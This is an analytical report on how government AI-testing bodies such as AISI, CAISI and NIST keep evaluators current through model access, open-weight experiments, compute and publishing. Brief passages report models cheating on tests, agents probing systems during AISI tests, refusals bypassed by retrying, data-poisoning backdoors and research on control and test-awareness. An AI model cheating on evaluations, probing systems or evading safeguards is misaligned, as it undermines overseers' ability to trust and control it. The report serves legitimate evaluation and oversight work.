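Government specialists test frontier models and increasingly use them in their own work. By July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in federal code, according to Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives a more detailed example, in which the institute's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform.

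They worked on a staging copy, which was separate from the live platform and held no real data but had the same weaknesses. The imagined attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. AISI tried three methods:

- A commercial coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An agent probed the staging copy by itself, in a test built with AISI's evaluation software.
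- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most human time. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest.

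The other two methods both found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

Staff time can cost more than that. Suppose a model reports 100 serious flaws and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one. At AISI's top salary of £145,000 and 1,650 working hours a year, those 50 hours would cost about £4,400.

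These results give some support to the view that AI tools help staff with older knowledge keep up. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. An engineer who had never seen an attack like the five-step one could learn from it. Using a frontier model every day also keeps her up to date on what such models can do.

The study also gives reason to worry that the tools hide what staff no longer understand. The models rated the severity of their own findings, but AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important ones from the false alarms. Someone with weaker knowledge might accept the ratings and spend weeks fixing harmless flaws. Her manager would see a long list of completed repairs and might think her knowledge was up to date. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either, given the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found.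 A model may also give outdated advice about the newest models unless it looks them up, because its built-in knowledge ends with its training data.

Much of the experienced engineers' contribution came from knowing their own code and how secure systems work, which depends little on the latest AI models. This suggests that the tools are better at supplying current facts than at replacing basic knowledge. A specialist with strong but slightly dated knowledge could therefore benefit a good deal from them, while a weak specialist might only appear to. However, this was a single exercise, and AISI did not compare staff with different levels of knowledge. A manager could make that comparison by asking staff to sort real reports from false ones without a model's help.

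### Relying on the developers' permission

A developer can easily withhold a model from AISI. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the news from the Financial Times, which described it as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. AISI had recently published criticism of the company's models, but British officials suspected that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist in general.

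Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The evidence since then is mixed. The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But there have also been reports that the developers of both models would withhold new models from the institute.

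AISI's staff learn enough from this access to justify the risk of losing it. They learned that their cyber ranges were becoming too easy, that models cheat and that token limits hid some abilities, and they would keep this knowledge even if every developer withdrew access. But their knowledge of current models would start to go out of date, and they could no longer warn ministers about a model before its release. The risk is greatest if a government plans as though access were guaranteed. Working with several developers reduces it, because staff can keep practising on one company's model when another withholds its own.

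Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth". A legal duty would be firmer than a memorandum that either side can ignore. But a British law might not reach a company that kept its model off the British market, and it could not override American export controls such as those of June 2026. In either case, a government could be sure of keeping access only to models whose weights it already held, which in practice means open-weight models.

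## Government computing power and open-weight models for experiments

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once a government has downloaded it. The government still needs hardware to run it, usually at least eight specialised AI chips (GPUs) for the leading open-weight models of 2026. These models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so staff who work only with them see new abilities late.

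### Experiments that need the weights

Testers who hold the weights can train a model further without asking anyone. If a model fails a set of chemistry tasks, a tester can fine-tune it on a few hundred solved examples, then test it on new tasks of the same kind. If its score jumps, the model probably had most of the ability already, because so little training could hardly have taught it the chemistry.

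Government staff can also study how training changes a model. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Moonshot published the weights of both models, so a laboratory with enough chips can compare their internals.

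While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher could record them for 1,000 prompts, half obviously tests and half resembling ordinary use, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier works on new prompts, the activations probably carry information about whether the model is in a test, unless the groups differ in some other way, such as length. The researcher could then alter those activations and see whether the model behaves differently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, requires a model's weights.

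Holding the weights also makes a test easier to repeat, because nobody else can update the model between runs. The same weights can still give different answers, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. The order in which the chips add numbers can also vary with their workload, which slightly changes the probabilities. To repeat a test exactly, a tester has to fix the random seed and the software version, and should preferably also fix the number of requests running at once.

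An agency could use an old open-weight model to measure how fast its testing methods go out of date. It could test a model from 2025 with the scaffold and token limit its staff used that year, then again with the ones they use now. Because the model is the same, any systematic rise in the score comes from better testing. If the score rose from 20% to 35%, the old method missed about two-fifths of what the new one found.

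Privacy matters most for secret tests. Prompts to a closed model usually pass through the developer's computers, so the developer could learn the questions and train a later model on them, even by accident. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends the developer nothing. Its staff can also try a half-finished method without a developer seeing their mistakes.

### How many chips a model needs

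The first thing to work out is whether the model will fit in the chips' memory:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 743 billion parameters, which take up about 1,486 GB at two bytes each. Rounding each parameter to fit in one byte halves this to about 743 GB, though testers should check that the rounding has not weakened the model.

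The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, lists a minimum of 1,786 GB for the two-byte version, about 20% more than the weights alone. With the same 20% allowance, the one-byte version needs about 890 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so this version needs seven. Servers usually hold eight, and vLLM's *GLM-5.2* confirms that one such server is enough. A server with eight older H100 chips has only 640 GB, too little even for the weights.

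| Version of GLM-5.2 | Weights | Minimum memory | Chips needed for that memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 1,486 GB | 1,786 GB | 13 H200 |
| One byte per parameter | 743 GB | About 890 GB | 7 H200 |
| Mostly half a byte per parameter | 465 GB | 558 GB | 4 B200 |

The smallest version averages more than half a byte per parameter because some parts of the model are stored in a more precise format. It runs only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

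GLM-5.2 uses only about 39 billion of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method, Adam, uses about 16 bytes for every parameter it trains: two for the parameter, two for the direction in which to change it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. Training all of GLM-5.2 this way would take about 11,900 GB, which requires 85 H200 chips in eleven servers, plus memory for the intermediate results of each training step.

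Most fine-tuning experiments can avoid the memory demands of training every parameter by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. If the added parameters equal 1% of the model, they need about 120 GB of memory on top of the 1,486 GB for the frozen weights. Two eight-chip servers would probably be enough for short training examples.

### What it costs to run

In June 2026 the cloud company Spheron charged $44.16 an hour for a server with eight H200s, or $26.80 for spare capacity that it could take back at any time. At the full price, one server costs about $7,400 a week or $387,000 a year, which is about 4% of CAISSI's budget. The eleven servers needed for full training would cost about $82,000 a week.

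An idle server costs as much as a busy one. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* gives speeds of 75 tokens a second for a single request and 658 in total for 16 requests at once, using a compressed version of the model. If a server at Spheron's full price ran at those speeds, a million tokens would cost about $164 with one request at a time and $19 with 16 at once. Learning to keep the chips busy is therefore worth a good deal of an engineer's time.

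For ordinary tests, paying a company that already runs the model is often cheaper. AISI estimates that a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price, so a week's rent for a server would buy about 160 runs. An agency's own server makes more sense for experiments that need privacy or direct access to the weights.

Hardware can also quickly become too small for new models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 GB, even though the format uses only about half a byte per parameter. An agency that had bought one H200 server for GLM-5.2 in June could not have loaded Kimi K3 on it a month later. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, although Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100s for $64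 an hour. The sizing formula stayed useful, but the number of chips an agency needed changed within weeks.

### Public supercomputers in Britain

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes it as a service for public researchers, universities and smaller companies. Users apply for GPU hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour.

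The Gateway route is the easiest way to get time on the government's supercomputers. UKRI, the national research funder, describes it in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* as open to first-time users and people testing their code. UKRI awards up to 10,000 GPU hours, which the project must use within three months. That would keep 16 GPUs running for 26 days, long enough for a serious study of a large model's activations. Full training on 88 GPUs would use up the award in less than five days.

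A larger scheme, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months. It invites applications from the public sector, so a regulator could apply. Its priorities include medical research, nuclear fusion and new materials, but not safety testing, so an evaluation team might struggle to show that its project fits.

Demand also makes the timing uncertain, so a tester who needs to examine a new model next week cannot plan around a competition for computing time. In a related scheme for innovators, StartupMag reports, the best applications get GPU hours first, and a partial lottery decides among the middle group until the hours run out. Isambard-AI also serves the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund. A start-up can receive up to a million GPU hours, as much as 100 of the largest Gateway projects, according to the University of Bristol's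 *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

AISI is in a better position than other regulators because the government promised it priority access to Isambard-AI when it set up the institute in 2023. A financial or medical regulator that wanted to experiment with open-weight models would more likely have to apply for computing time, rent it, or borrow it from AISI.

### American and European machines

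The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines computing from federal agencies, universities and companies, and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the centre's budget as $35 million over five years. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply the computing, train users and run a single website for them.

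Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly cycle for allocating computing time, which is quick for public research. Setting up the centre was much slower. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals on 2 September 2025, and the award came on 1 September 2026.

The centre is intended for researchers, educators and students, so CAISSI's testers may benefit mainly through universities. For example, a professor could use NAIRR to study how an open-weight model detects tests, then bring the method to a federal agency on secondment.

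*Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Discoverer public supercomputer in Bulgaria, explains how to run a large open-weight model on one server with eight H200 chips. The guide shows that the technical side is manageable, but an AI Office tester would still need an allocation of computing time and then have to wait for the scheduler, a program that holds each job until enough chips are free.

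Shared supercomputers suit fine-tuning much better than cyber tests. Fine-tuning can run overnight, save its progress and resume after an interruption. A cyber test needs a model that stays available for hours, a set of simulated computers for it to attack and strict isolation from other users. Ordinary users rarely have the administrator rights to set this up. A university would also have good reason to refuse an agent that might probe its systems, as agents have done in AISI's own tests. Classified test material needs a machine with security approval.

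To experiment with open-weight models, an agency needs its own isolated servers or a contract to rent commercial ones. A private customer can rent them in minutes, but an agency may first spend months on purchasing rules and security checks. It can shorten the wait by agreeing on terms before it needs the chips. The contract should specify an amount of memory and allow upgrades, because a contract that names a particular chip could be out of date before the first experiment.

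### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. For each, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That limit is low by current standards, but the same closed models were closest when AISI used 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks.

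The other part used cyber ranges, mainly The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Similar closed models on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

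AISI based its figure of 4 to 7 months on these results. The older figure of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of V4-Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders in cyber skills.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to raise the open-weight models' scores, so it probably underestimated those models slightly.

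The gap on general ability may be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when the first public closed model reached the same score on an index combining many tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release in December. An agency that avoided Chinese models would therefore be working with models further behind the closed ones.

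### What the delay means for staff

AISI's figures suggest that a specialist who practises only on open-weight models first sees a new cyber ability at least 4 to 7 months after people with access to the best closed models. In that time, on AISI's February trend, the tasks that closed models can complete become 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. She can read about the newer models and adjust her expectations, but she will not have seen them work herself.

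Her real delay is likely to be longer. Developers use their models before releasing them, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. The gap also widens between open-weight releases. Raschka found that by 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind instead of 64. The agency then has to find enough chips and get the model running.

A developer can also leave an ability out of an open-weight model. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to publish weights that advanced the frontier of cyber capability. The model kept its general coding skills. A tester who relied on its 64-day lag in general ability could badly misjudge how much she could learn from it about the hacking skills of closed models. If other developers do the same, some abilities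 may not reach open-weight models for years.

Even after an open-weight model first completes a task, it can remain much less reliable than the leading models. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together just before its weights were released, although the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a separate set of 41 software weaknesses, while the leading models did so on about 20.

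Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. Lower reliability limits what a tester can learn from practice. If her agent usually gets stuck at step 17, she rarely sees how an agent behaves near the end of an attack, when it may have stolen passwords and access to most of the network.

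Staff also learn little from open-weight models about the safeguards around a closed product. In AISI's comparison, V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. Someone who practised only on models like that would have a poor idea of how many hours of expert work it now takes to get past the safeguards on the best-defended closed models.

The delay matters much less for learning methods. A tester can use a seven-month-old model to learn how to build a scaffold, choose a token limit, read logs for cheating and analyse repeated runs. She may learn more from fine-tuning it than from asking a closed model thousands of questions.

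Practice on open-weight models can also save time with closed ones. If a developer gives an agency two weeks with an unreleased model, staff who have already debugged their cyber range on GLM-5.2 can start measuring on the first day. Testing with the older model will expose broken tools and badly written instructions, though a stronger model may still find a loophole that the older one missed.

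## Publishing research and building open-source testing tools

A tester with good access to models can still be using outdated methods. If her token limit is too low or her scoring program rewards cheating, she can run the same faulty test on every new model without noticing. Publishing the test gives people outside her agency a chance to find the fault, and if the software is open source, they can also fix it.

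### How publishing keeps staff current

A researcher who wants to publish has to read recent work to show what hers adds. Reviewers look for mistakes, and later researchers who reuse the method may find more. METR benefited from this kind of checking because it had released its time-horizon data, which let an outsider, ErnestScribbler, reanalyse it and work out how far errors in the human task times could shift the results.

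Publishing a draft can bring in criticism before a method becomes official advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings from the university's recent research on how reliable agents are. NIST's staff might have found that research anyway, but in the comment the researchers themselves explained why it mattered for the guidance.

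The freedom to publish also helps with recruitment. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists received and found in 2004 that employers who let scientists publish offered roughly 25% less. If AI researchers felt the same way, AISI's top salary of £145,000 would be worth as much to them as about £193,000 from an employer that did not let them publish. That would help AISI compete with a consultancy or a bank, but it would help little against a multimillion-dollar offer from an AI company.

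### What Inspect does

AISI's main contribution to other testers is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. A user defines each test as a task consisting of a set of problems, a solver, which is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and a scorer, which checks whether the answer is right. Inspect sends the problems to the user's chosen model, repeats them as many times as requested, stops runs that exceed the user's limits and logs every message.

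In 2024 the solver could be a single line of code that passed a question to the model. Agents made each part more complicated:

| Part of the task | Testing a chatbot | Testing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Questions with correct answers | Instructions, with files and simulated computers to work on |
| Solver | Sends the question and collects the reply | Lets the model use tools over many steps, within a token limit |
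| Scorer | Compares the reply with the correct answer | Checks what the agent achieved, while testers search the log for cheating |

Keeping the parts separate is useful because they go out of date at different speeds. For example, when AISI learned that its token limits were too low, a tester using Inspect could raise the limit without rewriting any problems. She can also replace an old scaffold and rerun last year's problems to see how much of a score increase comes from better elicitation.

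AISI has added companion tools as its needs changed. Beaumont lists one for sandboxes, one for cyber tests and ControlArena, which researchers use to study how to keep control of an agent that may be working against them. Inspect can also run agents that other people built, so testers can test a company's coding agent without recreating it.

Much of Inspect's value to AISI comes from outside contributions. AISI set up a companion collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Outside researchers have contributed many of its tests. METR moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect in January 2026, and Inspect also includes some of Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities.

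The American centre, now called CAISI, also uses Inspect. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems written at OpenAI, using a version that Britain's AISI hosts. It also rebuilt ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to run in Inspect. Because AISI already hosted FrontierScience, CAISI's testers could spend their time on the results.

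Shared software also spreads mistakes. If Inspect miscounted tokens, for instance, testers in several countries would get the same wrong answer and might take their agreement as confirmation. Such an error is easier to find because anyone can read the code, provided someone checks it.

### AISI's papers and grants

AISI publishes a great deal for a government body. Its red team alone listed 14 publications between February 2025 and late November 2026. The institute's first paper in *Science* examined how AI persuades people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how much the conversations changed the participants' opinions.

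Tailoring arguments to each person and using larger models had fairly small effects on how persuasive AI was, though many people had worried about both. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective methods filled conversations with factual claims but made those claims less accurate. An adviser who had mainly watched for personalised propaganda would have had to change her advice.

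The study also shows how slow journals are. AISI's researchers put it online in July 2025, and *Science* published it about five months later, in December. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles in about the same time. Posting a preprint first, as AISI did, lets other researchers use the findings before peer review is finished.

A joint study with Anthropic found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in every model tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. This overturned another reasonable belief, common among researchers, that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. The planted weakness only made the models produce gibberish, so the finding may not extend to more dangerous behaviour.

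Other publications cover foundational methods, which should stay useful for longer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluators can estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in a score. AISI has published related statistical methods, so staff at each institute can check their approach against the other's.

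AISI also pays outsiders to do research. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, started with £15 million in July 2025. A £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, and an earlier programme on AI's wider risks to society gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each. Beaumont says these programmes have attracted thousands of proposals. Reading them is an easy way for staff to find out what hundreds of research groups think is worth trying next, but reviewers whose knowledge is out of date may reject the most useful proposals.

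### The American halt

Before 2026 the American centre also published regularly. In late 2024 it and AISI published results from joint tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and in November it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

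In June, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that the centre was already doing.

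The order made part of that work classified. According to Budd (2026), a Republican senator, it directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Budd supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

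In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried in November.

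The halt was partial. The centre released its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI six days later. Both covered Chinese open-weight models, but the GLM-5.2 report also gives scores for American models, including Mythos Preview. In late November, NIST still featured the GLM-5.2 report on the centre's home page.

The centre also continued to work on its methods in public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, asks for comments on the centre's draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain by using AI. The centre's staff can therefore still learn from outside criticism of their methods, but they get much less outside criticism of their results for American models.

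### What the halt says about skill

A lack of reports is poor evidence that the centre's staff have fallen behind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said in July that testing and research were continuing as before. It adds that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

The GLM-5.2 report is more direct evidence and suggests that the testers were up to date that summer. They ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and reproduced two of its developer's published scores to check that compression had not weakened it. For the American models, they had system-level safeguards switched off when measuring ability and left on when measuring protection.

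To test whether an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, they first tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. They then used a program that searches for new attacks suited to each model. The centre's January 2025 hijacking study had shown why this second step is necessary.

The testers also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with what AISI found that month on its own short tasks. The agreement is reassuring, though two teams can make the same mistake, especially if they share software.

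However, those testers had built their skills before the pause. If losing outside criticism harms their work, the damage would appear gradually, in reports that nobody outside government can read. It would also be hard to separate from the effects of the centre's small budget and its changes of director. Congress could get a better answer by having a few security-cleared outside experts rerun a sample of the unpublished tests with current scaffolds and token limits. If their scores were much higher, the centre's methods would probably be out of date.

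### NIST's evaluation platform

A different part of NIST opened a public testing service in July, while the centre's reports on American models were on hold. NIST (2026) describes the service, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), as a closed environment for testing models on data that their developers have never seen. Data providers submit a private dataset and a task to learn how leading models perform on it, and model providers submit a model to learn how it compares with others.

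AISI gives Inspect away, and anyone can use it to run a test. With AITE, NIST instead keeps the data and has developers bring their models to it. As with DualChem, this means outsiders can't check the questions for errors.

The platform could keep NIST's staff in touch with specialists they would not otherwise meet, since its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Staff will not learn much about agents from it yet. The platform launched with results from a single model and will accept very few more in its first phase, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and plans a public leaderboard showing each model's scores and their uncertainty.

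NIST is also developing more general methods. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sought comments until October on a draft framework based on the idea that different uses of AI need different tests.

### Joint tests between countries

Governments can also correct one another's methods by testing the same model together. NAAIMES, the international network that includes AISI and CAISSI, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise covered ten languages, and the members could draw on speakers that no single institute employed. In 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

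The network then wrote down some of what it had learned. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of practices that members agree on and questions they have not settled. The unsettled questions may be more useful to a new tester, because they show which advice is likely to change.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, which shows how quickly two institutes can work when they already share methods. They kept the assessment short partly by referring readers to earlier reports for the scoring method, which puts all models on one scale. A lead of d points on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

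Publishing both July reports also exposed a discrepancy. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the American report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment. The gap is nearly three times that standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The two teams may have used different settings. The gap is too small to change any conclusion about the model, but readers can now ask what caused it, which they could not have done if either institute had kept its result secret.

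### The case against publishing

The worry reportedly behind the American pause has some merit. Criminals can use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, and a published jailbreak may work until the developer blocks it. Publishing attacks on open-weight models is riskier because those attacks keep working.

This is mainly an argument for leaving out details. The American centre published GLM-5.2's scores for answering sensitive biology questions but kept the questions private, and did not report whether the answers were correct. Red teams can also wait to describe a weakness until the developer has had time to fix it. Secrecy protects less when the developer has already announced how capable its model is, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some results, such as a working attack on a particular power grid, should stay classified.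 Cleared staff from another agency could review those, but they would be fewer and have less varied expertise than the outside researchers who might read a public paper.

Publishing also takes time away from oversight, because a tester who spends three months answering reviewers has less time to test the next model. But she can do most of the work that keeps her current without publishing in a journal. The American centre's full report on GLM-5.2 appeared a month after the model did, and AISI's first results for Mythos Preview took less than a week. An agency could routinely publish short reports and save full papers for findings that will still matter in a year or two.

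Testing tools need maintenance for as long as people use them, because developers change their programming interfaces, old tests stop working and volunteers send in code that somebody must check. Two engineers at AISI's top salary would cost about £333,000 a year with pensions, or 0.5% of the institute's yearly funding. That is cheap if the software saves other testers even a few weeks each. The greater risk is that the engineers leave and nobody replaces them, while testers in several countries keep relying on software that no longer suits the newest models.

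Researchers may also choose topics that impress other researchers. Reviewers like new ideas, and few would accept a paper that only repeats last year's test on this year's model, though a minister needs such repeated tests to see how fast AI is changing. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this affects AISI. Its red team now often studies models that misbehave on their own, a fashionable subject among AI safety researchers, but incidents in AISI's own tests gave staff good practical reasons to study it.

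## How cybersecurity agencies keep their skills current

Cybersecurity agencies had to keep up with changing technology long before any government tested an AI model, and their staff learn much of what they know from real attacks. The agencies have also added exercises, exams whose results expire, part-time experts from companies and planned staff turnover. An AI institute could copy several of these practices. The exams are the least suitable, because they depend on the skills in the syllabus staying useful for several years.

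That assumption is more reasonable for computer networks than for AI. Many organisations still run software that is ten or more years old, so a defender needs to know the old attacks as well as the new ones. An AI tester gains much less from knowing the quirks of a 2023 chatbot, since hardly anyone still runs it.

### Learning from real attacks

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, helps public bodies and important companies when somebody breaks into their networks. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) counts 3,586 security events its operations teams handled in 2025. The agency confirmed 1,366 of them as successful attacks, more than five per working day. Attackers largely determine what these teams practise, and they have good reason to try methods the defenders haven't seen.

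ANSSI also uses its responders' experience to improve its rules. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that his staff often face intruders who understand the victim's network better than the victim does, because the victim has no record of its digital subcontractors. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2025), ANSSI planned to require such a record under new EU security rules. Strubel also asked parliament to keep technical measures out of the law, because officials could not update them there as the technology changed.

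Responders need their own tools as well as access to the victim. When criminals attacked the regional government of Martinique in 2023, ANSSI sent a team to the island to diagnose the problem, then brought it back to Paris to do the repairs because it could work better there. An AI tester invited to examine a model on a developer's premises would face a similar trade-off, since she might have to leave her scaffold and log-reading software behind.

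Incidents teach staff only about attacks that somebody noticed, and responding to them takes time that staff could spend on study. After a series of intrusions into French government systems, the prime minister told ANSSI to set up a stronger response capability called REACTIV (Belfiore, *REACTIV*, September 2026). By December the government was struggling to add the cyber posts it needed (La Lettre, *Cyber*, 2026). If attacks increase faster than staff, responders will get plenty of practice but have less time to learn anything that isn't urgent.

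The practice transfers well to AI, but governments see few of the incidents. When somebody misuses a closed model, the developer has the logs. AISI learned a great deal from the July 2026 incident because it happened in one of AISI's own tests and staff could read the whole record. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office's staff could learn from these reports as ANSSI's learn from intrusions, if developers send enough of the original logs. They would learn little from a two-page summary about how to spot a similar incident.

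### Exercises

Agencies practise on simulated attacks in quiet periods. The best-known exercise is Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia runs every year. National teams defend the computer systems of a fictional country while a red team attacks them in real time. The defenders also report to their superiors and deal with legal questions and the press, as they would in a real crisis.

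ANSSI's exercise of 18 September 2025, REMPAR25, was much broader and involved 1,263 organisations. Strubel called that number unprecedented but modest for a whole country. An exercise of this size can show whether a hospital's managers know whom to call and how to keep treating patients. It probably improves specialists' skills less than a contest like the ten-day hacking competition ANSSI ran that April.

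Exercises can go out of date too. Organisers write the scenario months in advance, using attacks they already know, so a team can do very well against last year's methods. AISI's cyber ranges had this problem when models improved faster than the institute could build harder networks.

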